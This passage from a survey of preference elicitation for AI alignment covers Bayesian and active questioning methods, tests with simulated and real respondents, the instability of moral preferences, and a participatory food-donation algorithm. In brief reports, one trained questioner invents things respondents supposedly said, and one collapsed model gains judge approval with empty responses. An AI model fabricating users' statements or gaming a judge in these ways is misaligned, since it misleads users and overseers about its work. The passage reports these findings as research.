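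Norms could also avoid a problem with combining many people's preferences. To maximise average utility, the assistant has to compare how strongly the curry lovers and the stew lovers feel. The diners might find it easier to agree on a norm that doesn't need this comparison, such as alternating the two dishes. If they can't agree, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes using norms they would hypothetically accept, or giving each group its own system if this does little harm to others. But to work out what people would accept, the assistant has to know something about what they want, so it would still need to ask questions.

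*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that many social norms are oppressive and can shape people's preferences against their own interests. It proposes norms that people negotiate fairly, which may differ from those they currently follow. However, a machine that learns norms by observation sees only the current ones. If junior staff always eat last, they may think this is fair or may fear for their jobs. The machine would see the same behavior in both cases, but it could ask them in private.

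Conventions are also local, with silly rules especially likely to differ between towns, and they can become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose values adapt to changing conditions while their assistants pull them towards an older picture of those values. Let α be the strength of that pull and λ the share of the gap between the assistant's picture and the person's current values that the assistant closes at each step. If conditions change steadily and other people's influence is left out, the equations imply that a person's values lag 1 + α/λ times as far behind conditions as they would without the assistant. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the lag is five times as large.

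People in this model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a person and an assistant can keep trusting each other while the values of both become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as values change. The model assumes that conditions determine which values work best, so it can't show whether a change in norms is morally better.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating rules as stored agreements that an AI system can reconsider when circumstances change. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer apply once the emergency is over. To do this, the system needs to know why people adopted the rule. If a town stopped eating meat on Fridays because the butcher was closed, the system should ask the residents again when the butcher starts opening on Fridays.

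## Tests with simulated and recorded answers

A proof can put an upper limit on the number of questions a learner might need, but it doesn't show how a method will perform in a typical conversation. Researchers often test this with simulated respondents, which don't get tired or remember earlier rounds, so every method can question the same ones from the beginning. Other tests use recorded answers from people who have already filled in a whole questionnaire, and the learner sees an answer only when it selects that question. These answers contain people's real inconsistencies, but they can't show whether someone who answered 130 questions in the usual order would have answered eight of them the same way in another order.

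### Guessing well and asking well

A learner can do well because it chooses good questions or because it started with a lot of background knowledge. In the earlier example, the assistant that served everyone spicy food was right for 19 diners in 20 without asking anything. To separate these two causes, a test also needs a learner that asks nothing and relies on the population average, and one that has the same background knowledge as the learner being tested but picks its questions at random.

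### Preferences about explanations

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing tests of mathematics, science, and everyday reasoning into conversations with simulated people. Each problem has the same correct answer for everyone, but people want different explanations. For example, a worried patient may want plain language and reassurance, while a medical student wants technical terms.

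Language models wrote 100 personas with different personalities and levels of expertise. For each persona and problem, they decided which features of an explanation mattered, what the person wanted for each feature, and how much weight each feature had. The model being tested can ask the simulated person up to five questions. The person answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. Another model then grades the tested model's explanation on each feature, and the overall score is the weighted average. If plain language has a weight of 0.7 and reassurance 0.3, grades of 5 and 2 give a score of 4.1.

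Li and colleagues tested 21 language models from 2024 and 2025. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%), trying to learn people's preferences led to explanations that suited them less well than generic ones. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Personalising also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the person, 61.8% when they had the person's full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from having to ask about them.

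Language models generated these preferences, which is the only reason the researchers know them exactly. Three people judged which features were relevant in 20 of the scenarios. The models' labels matched the majority judgment 61.5% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing.

### Learning which preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* uses four of these tasks to test CAPE, the questioning method that starts from a population prior. CAPE first learns from earlier users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. One version sorts users into types. Suppose half of the earlier users were casual and half were formal. Among the casual users, 90% liked a conversational tone and 80% liked humour. Among the formal users, 20% liked a conversational tone and 10% liked humour. Before asking anything, CAPE estimates a 45% chance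 that a newcomer wants humour. The newcomer's answer about conversational tone changes this estimate, so CAPE learns about humour without asking about it. If the newcomer wants a conversational tone, the chance that they are the casual type rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that they want humour rises to 67%. If they don't want a conversational tone, the chance that they want humour falls to 18%.

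The experiments used another version of CAPE, which uses a linear formula to predict each preference from the answers so far. For each task, it chose questions either by information gain or by asking about the preference whose prediction was most uncertain, whichever had worked better in trials on that task. After five questions, CAPE predicted the rest of the person's profile, and a separate language model used the profile to write a response.

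In one example, two simulated people want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. One strongly wants it, so CAPE next asks about humour. The other strongly dislikes it, so CAPE asks about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each person's preferences.

Its main competitor was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which practised asking questions and received a single score for each final response. Both methods learned from the same complete profiles, but the language model had access to them only through its conversations and scores. In the table, a response written without any information about the person scores 0, and one based on their true profile scores 100.

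| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning by about 12 points but the population average by only about five. Reinforcement learning did worse on average than asking nothing, partly because it hardly reacted to the answers. When two people answered a question differently, its next question differed at most 28% of the time, compared with 39% to 62% for CAPE. In mathematics, reinforcement learning asked everyone the same questions. A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which questions were useful.

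Further tests measured the effects of CAPE's background knowledge and its choice of questions separately. Without the links between preferences, CAPE stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. With the links and five random questions, it closed 21% of the gap to a complete profile. Choosing the questions raised this to 24%, and five chosen questions did as well as six random ones. If these percentages are applied to the averages in the table, random questions add about five points to the population average, and choosing the questions adds less than one more. Nearly all of CAPE's score therefore comes from what it knew beforehand and from using each answer to predict others.

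The test may have put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. The researchers removed preferences that appeared in at least 10% of the tasks, which makes a fixed list of questions less useful. They also used simulated respondents who said as little as possible. With more talkative ones, the reinforcement learner made up things the respondent had supposedly said earlier, and the respondent accepted them, though a real person might have objected.

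### When random choices do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied whether choosing which responses to compare helps when training language models. Each of four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, wrote several responses to a prompt. A judge model picked the better response in selected pairs, and training made the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. The cycle then repeated with new responses.

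One version selected pairs at random. The active version first selected the prompts for which the model was least certain what to write, then selected the pairs of responses whose implicit scores from the model differed most. Both versions used the same number of labels.

Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs in tests by Oh and colleagues, who measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. When they trained the smallest model to avoid harmful responses, this win rate was 60.9% with random pairs and 61.5% with active selection under one strong judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it was 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection. Active selection also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds per round instead of nine. The extra running time could be worthwhile if it saved people time by reducing the number of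 labels needed, but it didn't reliably do so in these tests.

The exception was when training damaged a model's general abilities. With a weak judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on seven standard tests fell by an average of 12 percentage points over three runs with random pairs, but by only 0.4 points with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection can prevent such collapses but never brings a meaningful gain in win rate. But in this case the average win rate was 97% with active selection and 79% with random pairs, though a single collapsed run out of three could explain most of that difference.

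The collapses also show the danger of replacing people with a judge model. In one case, Gemma-2B's responses became shorter and shorter until it returned nothing for any of 16 test prompts. Its win rate was still above 70%, though people would be unlikely to prefer empty responses that often.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule for choosing comparisons, so their results don't rule out others. Their rule favoured pairs the model already scored very differently, whereas Zhao and Jun recommend asking about pairs whose order is still uncertain. Oh and colleagues also note that much larger models might behave differently.

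### Film tastes in five questions

Choosing which questions to ask looks more useful when a learner can ask one person only a few. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with film recommendations. A language model turned the ratings of each of 200 real users in the MovieLens dataset into a paragraph about that user's taste. An answering model then played the user, basing its replies on the paragraph.

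The questioning model writes several guesses about the person's taste, discards those that fit the earlier answers poorly, and treats the rest as equally likely. It proposes eight multiple-choice questions, estimates how a person with each taste would answer them, and asks the one with the highest information gain. After each answer it recommends ten films, which the answering model rates from 1 to 5 using the hidden paragraph.

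BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model that simply generated its own questions. A version that instead chose the question with the least predictable answer showed no such improvement, for the same reason that the question about meat failed in the dinner example. This version tracked possible tastes in the same way as BED-LLM, so the difference between them came from the choice of questions.

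Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on the game 20 Questions, where a player has to identify something by asking yes/no questions. GPT-4o identified the animal 45% of the time with simple prompting and 93% of the time with BED-LLM. When it used the same lists of guesses and questions but chose the question itself instead of using BED-LLM's formula, it succeeded 70% of the time. Without the step that discards guesses inconsistent with earlier answers, BED-LLM succeeded only 25% of the time, which is worse than simple prompting.

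BED-LLM's advantage in the film test was clearest when the questioning and answering models were of different kinds. This is encouraging, because people's answers won't exactly match the questioning model's predictions either. But the test didn't use the real users' ratings to score the recommendations. If the paragraph misdescribed someone's taste, a learner could score well by recommending films that person would dislike.

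### Eight questions from a long survey

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used recorded answers from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics, and trust. Its system learned how answers go together from 3,956 American and British respondents, then questioned 848 others. The system describes each person with 32 numbers and tracks its uncertainty about them. At each step it asks the question with the highest expected information about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first question.

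On average, VISTA stopped after 8.1 of 131 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would bring. The first question brought 43.5% of the improvement, and the first two together brought 70.1%. A standard adaptive testing method stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the improvement. With the best setting of its stopping rule, it reached 42.2%.

The difference is smaller than the percentages suggest. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best setting of the standard method, which implies that even the full questionnaire improves accuracy by only about three points. This lead also combines the effects of two differences between the methods. The standard method chooses questions differently, and it has less background knowledge because it places everyone on a single scale.

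Xu and colleagues also tested VISTA on a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science, and their general beliefs about the world. VISTA achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement after about eight questions, and the standard method achieved 58.3% after nearly ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test on this survey, VISTA used each person's inferred values to steer a language model's answers. This improved accuracy overall but reduced it by 3.7 points on questions where the person held the majority view, so personalisation can lead a system away from a guess that was already right.

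VISTA and BED-LLM were tested on a different task from the one Oh and colleagues studied. That study used thousands of labels to teach a model one general standard of behaviour, so random pairs had many chances to cover what the model needed to learn. A wasted question matters much more when a learner can ask one person only eight. CAPE also used few questions, but the links between preferences made even random ones useful. Choosing questions carefully therefore seems most valuable when questions are scarce, some reveal much more than others, and answers to the less useful ones don't help predict other preferences.

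### Stating preferences in words

People can also say what matters to them before the first comparison. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, describe a learner whose features are concepts with names, such as safety, speed, and scenery for a driving route. Suppose a user asks for a safe, scenic route and adds that they are in no hurry. A language model turns this into several possible sets of weights, and the learner gives more probability to weights close to them. It then combines the user's words with their answers to pairwise comparisons:

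P(weights | answers, words) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | words).

The first factor on the right is the Bradley-Terry model, and the second is a prior based on the user's own description.

Mahmud and colleagues first chose comparisons at random to isolate the effect of the words. With few comparisons, MAPLE predicted simulated users' choices better than a method that learned from comparisons alone, and the gap narrowed as comparisons were added. In a simulated household, MAPLE predicted 92% of choices correctly after five answers, while the comparison-only method predicted 82%.

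The results depended heavily on which language model was used to interpret the instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy in the household was only 83%, and the robot's plans were 3.90 units of cost worse than the best ones, compared with 1.40 for comparisons alone. The model had badly misinterpreted some instructions, and five answers were too few to correct the mistakes.

MAPLE also tries to avoid questions that people can't answer. In the routing test, simulated users couldn't answer when the two routes were too similar on the concepts that mattered most to them. They could answer about 64% of all comparisons, but only 43% of those the learner selected because the outcome was most uncertain. MAPLE has a language model go through the most informative questions and pick the first one it predicts the person can answer. This raised the share of selected questions that users could answer to 58%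 and improved the learner's predictions.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a long enough list of questions, this filter helps only if the model's chance of recognising an answerable question and its chance of recognising an unanswerable one add up to more than 1. The sum is exactly 1 for a model that tosses a coin. In the routing test, it was 0.95 for a small Mistral model and 1.34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the household test, users could answer only about one in five of the selected questions, and even the better filter made little difference.

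### When preferences don't fit the learner's assumptions

Most of these simulated respondents had fixed preferences that the learner could represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, instead simulated people whose preferences changed over time or with the order of the questions, didn't fit the learner's type of model, or were very noisy. In some of these cases, active learning did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes it did worse.

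If the assistant has stopped asking about spice because it is confident that the resident likes it, it won't detect a later change in taste. An assistant that asks at random will eventually ask about spice again. An assistant that uses the wrong type of model may never ask the questions that would expose the mistake, as with the false relations described earlier. Active learners also often favour close comparisons, where noise makes answers least reliable.

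Active learning still worked when preferences changed only a little, the noise was low, and the learner's model was approximately right. Keswani and colleagues warn that moral judgements may not meet these conditions, citing psychological research on how people make them.

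## Experiments with people answering the questions

Researchers can't look up a person's true utility function, so in experiments with people they measure a learner's success in other ways. Some tell participants what to want and check whether the learner works it out. Others have the learner predict answers it hasn't seen, or ask participants to rate what it produces. A learner can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

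### Asking about what the teaching missed

People who teach a robot by demonstration can't attend to everything at once. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee and carefully avoids a laptop, but doesn't notice how close the mug comes to a person. The robot may infer that distance to people doesn't matter, and then has to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu make the robot discard what it inferred about features the person neglected while teaching it. They detect these features from variation in the demonstrations, using an earlier method of theirs, and use a language model to identify features irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, assumes the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero, and starts over on the neglected ones. It then chooses questions by information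 gain, which leads it to ask the person to compare movements that differ on the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

The simulations covered two tabletop scenes and 20 combinations of neglected features. On average, the corrected prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene with a stove, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction a sharp utensil pointed.

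Twelve people then took part in a user study with the coffee scene. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. Each participant answered questions under four conditions: with and without the corrected prior, and in each case with and without the explanation of what to focus on. In each condition, they compared ten pairs of simulated movements for a robot whose teaching had neglected the laptop and ten pairs for one whose teaching had neglected the person.

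The corrected prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward function, by similar amounts, and the two together worked best. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer, lowering the average workload rating from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. The prior made no difference to workload. Participants didn't significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One liked knowing what the robot was unclear about, but another wasn't sure how much to prioritize that feature over the others.

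That participant had noticed a weakness. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, the robot can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should widen the person's focus as it becomes more certain.

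The study shows that the gains found in simulation can also occur with people's answers, but the robot's task was easier because the participants gave no demonstrations themselves and the robot received a correct list of the neglected features. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected discarded good evidence and started from a worse position.

### Saying what should change

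People usually know why they reject a movement, but a pairwise comparison doesn't let them explain. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people could watch one movement and say how it should differ, for example "move farther from the stove".

Their method places movements on a map and learns a direction on it for each remark. Going in that direction from the movement the person saw leads to an imagined, improved movement. The learner treats the remark as a choice of this movement over the original. It also assumes that the person mentioned the change that mattered most, so it treats the improved movement as better than those that other possible remarks would have produced.

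Ten people tested this with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks in one part of the study and answered 20 pairwise comparisons in the other. Half started with the remarks and half with the comparisons. After every five rounds, they rated the best movement according to what the robot had learned so far. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks. Remarks also scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey afterwards. Each round took 11.3% less time with remarks, even though people had to type them, because watching two movements and choosing between similar ones took longer.

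However, eight of the ten participants called comparisons convenient, while six said the same of remarks. The system also needed background knowledge to interpret remarks, so the researchers first trained it on 321 movements and several hundred sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. It would have had more difficulty understanding a participant who cared about something else.

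Another study with ten people compared active learning, which selects the movements to show, with showing random movements. Survey scores were 8.3% higher with active learning, but the difference in ratings of the robot's movements wasn't statistically significant. Each participant saw 20 of only 32 possible movements, so the random and chosen selections must have overlapped heavily. We can therefore learn little from this test about how useful active learning would be with thousands of possible movements.

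### Interviews by a language model

A language model can ask about almost anything without a researcher first listing the features. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

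One version of the interviewer invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Another asked yes/no questions, and a third asked open questions. Other participants instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles, other groups labelled real examples, chosen either at random or by an active learning method that drew on 15 clusters of articles. The experiments had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

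Afterwards, each person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what the person had told it. Its score for a case was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved during the five minutes, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that learned the same amount only at the end.

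Interviews beat written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes/no questions beat them for all three subjects, although the study had too few participants to establish the difference for the bread question. For articles, the interviews also did significantly better than labelled examples, including the actively chosen ones, and open questions did best. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

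For email addresses, the written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than no information. This could be chance, but some people's descriptions contradicted their later judgments. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A concrete case can remind people of an exception they forgot when stating the rule.

An interviewer might also change what people want. Li and colleagues compared the judgments of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written paragraphs, and saw no shift. But with groups this size, a shift of ten percentage points on any one question could easily go unnoticed.

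GATE gets its background knowledge from the language model's training, which covers what people tend to care about and which preferences usually occur together. The study doesn't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the choice of questions. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions but didn't calculate information gain, which BED-LLM does.

### Features that people can read and correct

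Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested more directly whether knowledge of the relevant features helps. A computer may describe a film or a moral dilemma with 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices can't determine a separate weight for each. In their method, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named features, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for dilemmas. The learner then needs only ten weights.

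About 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices between films. The learner predicted each choice from the person's other choices. Some participants also saw three of the learner's inferences after each choice, such as that they love emotional depth. They could either keep or remove each inference, or move it along a five-level scale. The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed to accuracy.

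| Addition | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named features instead of ten random combinations of the numbers | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, added to the named features | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adjusting inferences on a scale, added to the named features | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row fairly tests whether the features are relevant, because both learners estimated ten weights. A stricter comparison used the ten combinations of numbers that capture the most variation between options. The named features did better than these combinations for dilemmas and about equally well for films, so for films their advantage is that people can read and correct them.

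Corrections helped most after a few choices and helped less as choices accumulated, just as a prior does. The questions weren't chosen adaptively, so these gains come from background knowledge and the extra feedback.

In every condition, participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even for films with the keep-or-remove method, where the corrections didn't improve accuracy. People may like a description because they helped write it or because it is how they want to see themselves. An assistant shouldn't take their approval as proof that it can predict what they will choose.

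The best kind of question may also change during a conversation. In a preliminary study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose between possible replies from a recommendation system. They mostly preferred questions about attributes at first and questions about particular items later. For the dinner assistant, this would mean asking about spice before asking about a specific curry.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from conversations with simulated people. In a test, 34 real participants preferred its personalised responses in 62% of comparisons. But the study also concluded that population data could identify which features people commonly care about, but not whether an individual wanted more or less of each. Most people may care how spicy dinner is, for instance, but the assistant still has to find out whether each person wants more chilli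 or none.

### The same question on another day

All of these methods learn from answers given in one sitting. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

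One of the repeated pairs in the second study was:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Participants chose patient A 63% of the time. The average participant gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. Someone who answers this way, independently on each occasion, would give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time.

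In both studies, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time on pairs that divided participants, but about 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Only five of those 52 gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones. The best predictor of a change was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients' total scores were similar.

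Active learning often produces questions about such close decisions. The Bradley-Terry model predicts inconsistent answers to these questions, so some of the instability is noise that learners already allow for. The "I can't decide" button described earlier would let people say they are indifferent or torn instead of choosing differently each time.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the rules people seemed to follow. They fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since artificial participants who always followed one strict list of priorities produced models that agreed on about 88%. Models of different people agreed on about 74%. People may differ more than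 this small gap suggests, because the models compared between people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had less fitting error.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

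Some people relied increasingly on the features that mattered most to them, while others kept using many features but weighted them differently from session to session. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and rules were both unstable than for people whose answers and rules were both stable. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less and less accurately. An assistant that learned someone's preferences only once could therefore be out of date within days.

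### Finding preferences or creating them

One explanation is that people often don't have a complete ranking in mind before being asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who argue that people construct many preferences when asked. They use whichever considerations come to mind, so their answers may change when something else is salient. In a well-known example, people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing.

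*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes this from two other reasons why answers vary. Suppose the resident chooses curry on Monday and stew on Tuesday. They might have thought about flavour on Monday and health on Tuesday, and care about both. They might have no preference because they have never tasted either dish. Or they might pick whichever dish comes first on the menu. A learner should take account of flavour and health, but it shouldn't invent a preference in the second case or learn to value menu positions in the third. The standard models of noisy choice treat all three as the same kind of variation.

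The wording of a question can also affect which reward function a robot learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared a neutral question about robot behaviour with questions designed to match a particular model of how people judge. One model assumes people compare the total reward each robot collects, and another assumes they compare how far each robot falls short of the best it could have done. For example, a cook with excellent ingredients may serve a better dinner than a cook with leftovers but make worse decisions, so "Which dinner is better?" and "Which cook did better?" would have different answers. The answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often when the wording matched the model the learner used.

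In that experiment, wording helped people and the learner interpret the question the same way. But when wording pushes people towards one option, collecting more answers doesn't correct the bias. Suppose 60% of diners prefer curry to stew. If a random fifth of all diners give the wrong answer, 56% of answers still favour curry. If the wording instead leads a fifth of the curry lovers to say "stew" and affects nobody else, only 48% of answers favour curry, so stew wins even though fewer answers are wrong (12% rather than 20%).

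*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) discusses choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer for the opposite one and may even explain why they chose the answer they didn't give. In its tests, targeted errors did far more damage to training than the same number of random errors. It also cites experiments, including one on voting intentions, in which the swaps affected people's later choices. A learner that misreads an answer and repeats the misreading back to the person could therefore create the preference it wrongly inferred.

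### Ways to recover stable priorities

These findings are compatible with people having stable priorities. The participants in the kidney studies were almost perfectly consistent when one patient had a clear advantage, which would be hard to explain if they made up their values for each question. The difficulty is mostly with close decisions, unfamiliar options and misleading questions.

Repeating a question reduces the effect of random variation in the answers. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers matches it 95% of the time, and the majority of five 98%. This triples or quintuples the number of questions, so Boerstler and colleagues recommend it for difficult questions with high stakes. The repeats should come on different days and in a different order, since people may remember a recent answer and a fixed order would repeat the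 same bias. If the answers remain evenly split, the learner has found out that the person is close to indifferent or can't decide, and more repetition won't produce a preference.

Asking for reasons can show why an answer changed. If a resident now prefers stew because a doctor told them to avoid chilli, that reason should affect future dinners, whereas misreading the menu should not. However, people's explanations can be wrong, as choice blindness shows, so the learner should check whether the explanations predict later choices. In the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people's corrections did so in three of the four conditions.

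Reflection is harder to evaluate because it can look like fatigue. The participants who relied on fewer features over time may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have tired of reading about eight features. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues point out that a learner should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, but that choices alone don't show which case it is. They suggest, among other things, showing people their inconsistent answers. The assistant could show the resident their two answers about curry and stew and ask which one to follow.

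Until it is clear how stable someone's preferences are, there is also reason to keep asking them a few questions whose answers already seem predictable, as the simulations by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues suggested.

### Who took part

The robot studies had only ten or twelve participants each. Because every participant tried each method, such studies can detect large average effects, but they can easily miss a minority for whom a method works badly. If one person in ten found the explanations in *Asking Smarter Questions* unhelpful, a group of twelve would have a 28% chance of including no such person. The participants in that study were also young, averaging 24. Studies can be larger even when they need participants to return. *PRISM-X* (2026) re-recruited 530 people from an earlier study and had each evaluate a model personalised with their own past ratings alongside models without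 that personal training.

The larger studies described here mostly recruited people through online panels, and those who stay in a study may differ from those who drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the 2025 kidney study, only a third completed three or more sessions. If people who answered more consistently were also more likely to return, the results understate how often people change their answers.

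Most participants also had little at stake. The kidney patients were fictional, and the people choosing between them were neither doctors nor patients. Boerstler and colleagues note that people with direct experience might change their answers more or less often, and for different reasons. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients may be content with either choice, even though the choice matters to the patients.

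## Use in real public decisions

In the United States, kidney patients have helped decide who receives a transplant. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how objections to the allocation rules in the early 2000s led to public consultations. The rules considered time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained, and critics worried that they were unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. The process took 20 years and many rounds of feedback from patients, advocates and experts. Doctors and patient groups praised the resulting formula, which weighed ten factors.

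Researchers have since tried to learn a community's preferences in a year or less, sometimes in an hour. Few of these attempts have led to a binding decision.

### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with charities, and volunteers deliver it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive too far. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the people involved design the algorithm.

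The researchers worked for a year with staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant first compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. Eight features described each case, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each feature, using a model similar to Bradley-Terry.

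Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule, and many then answered more comparisons to retrain the model learned from their earlier answers. Fifteen people then chose between their two models without knowing which was which, and ten chose the learned model over their written rule. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%.

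Comparing options and writing a rule sometimes brought out different preferences. One staff member's comparisons emphasised travel time, because making them reminded her of daily operations, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter preferred his written rule, although it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

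For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also said how much influence each group should have, and *WeBuildAI* used the average of their answers.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

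One staff member's model therefore counted about eight times as much as one donor's. Nearly all participants gave staff the most weight, because staff know the whole operation. The algorithm recommends twelve organisations, and a staff member makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those staff had made.

| Measure | Staff | Algorithm |
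|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a still lower inequality score of 32, so the more even distribution doesn't show that the participants' judgments helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because neither staff nor random selection favoured those areas. However, a test on past donations can't show whether staff would follow the recommendations or volunteers would accept the trips. Lee and colleagues planned to use the system in the field next.

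In interviews, all participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer nevertheless lost some trust in the nonprofit when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and income. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time, but they learned that some volunteers gave equal weight to the recipients' needs.

### When points and reasons conflict

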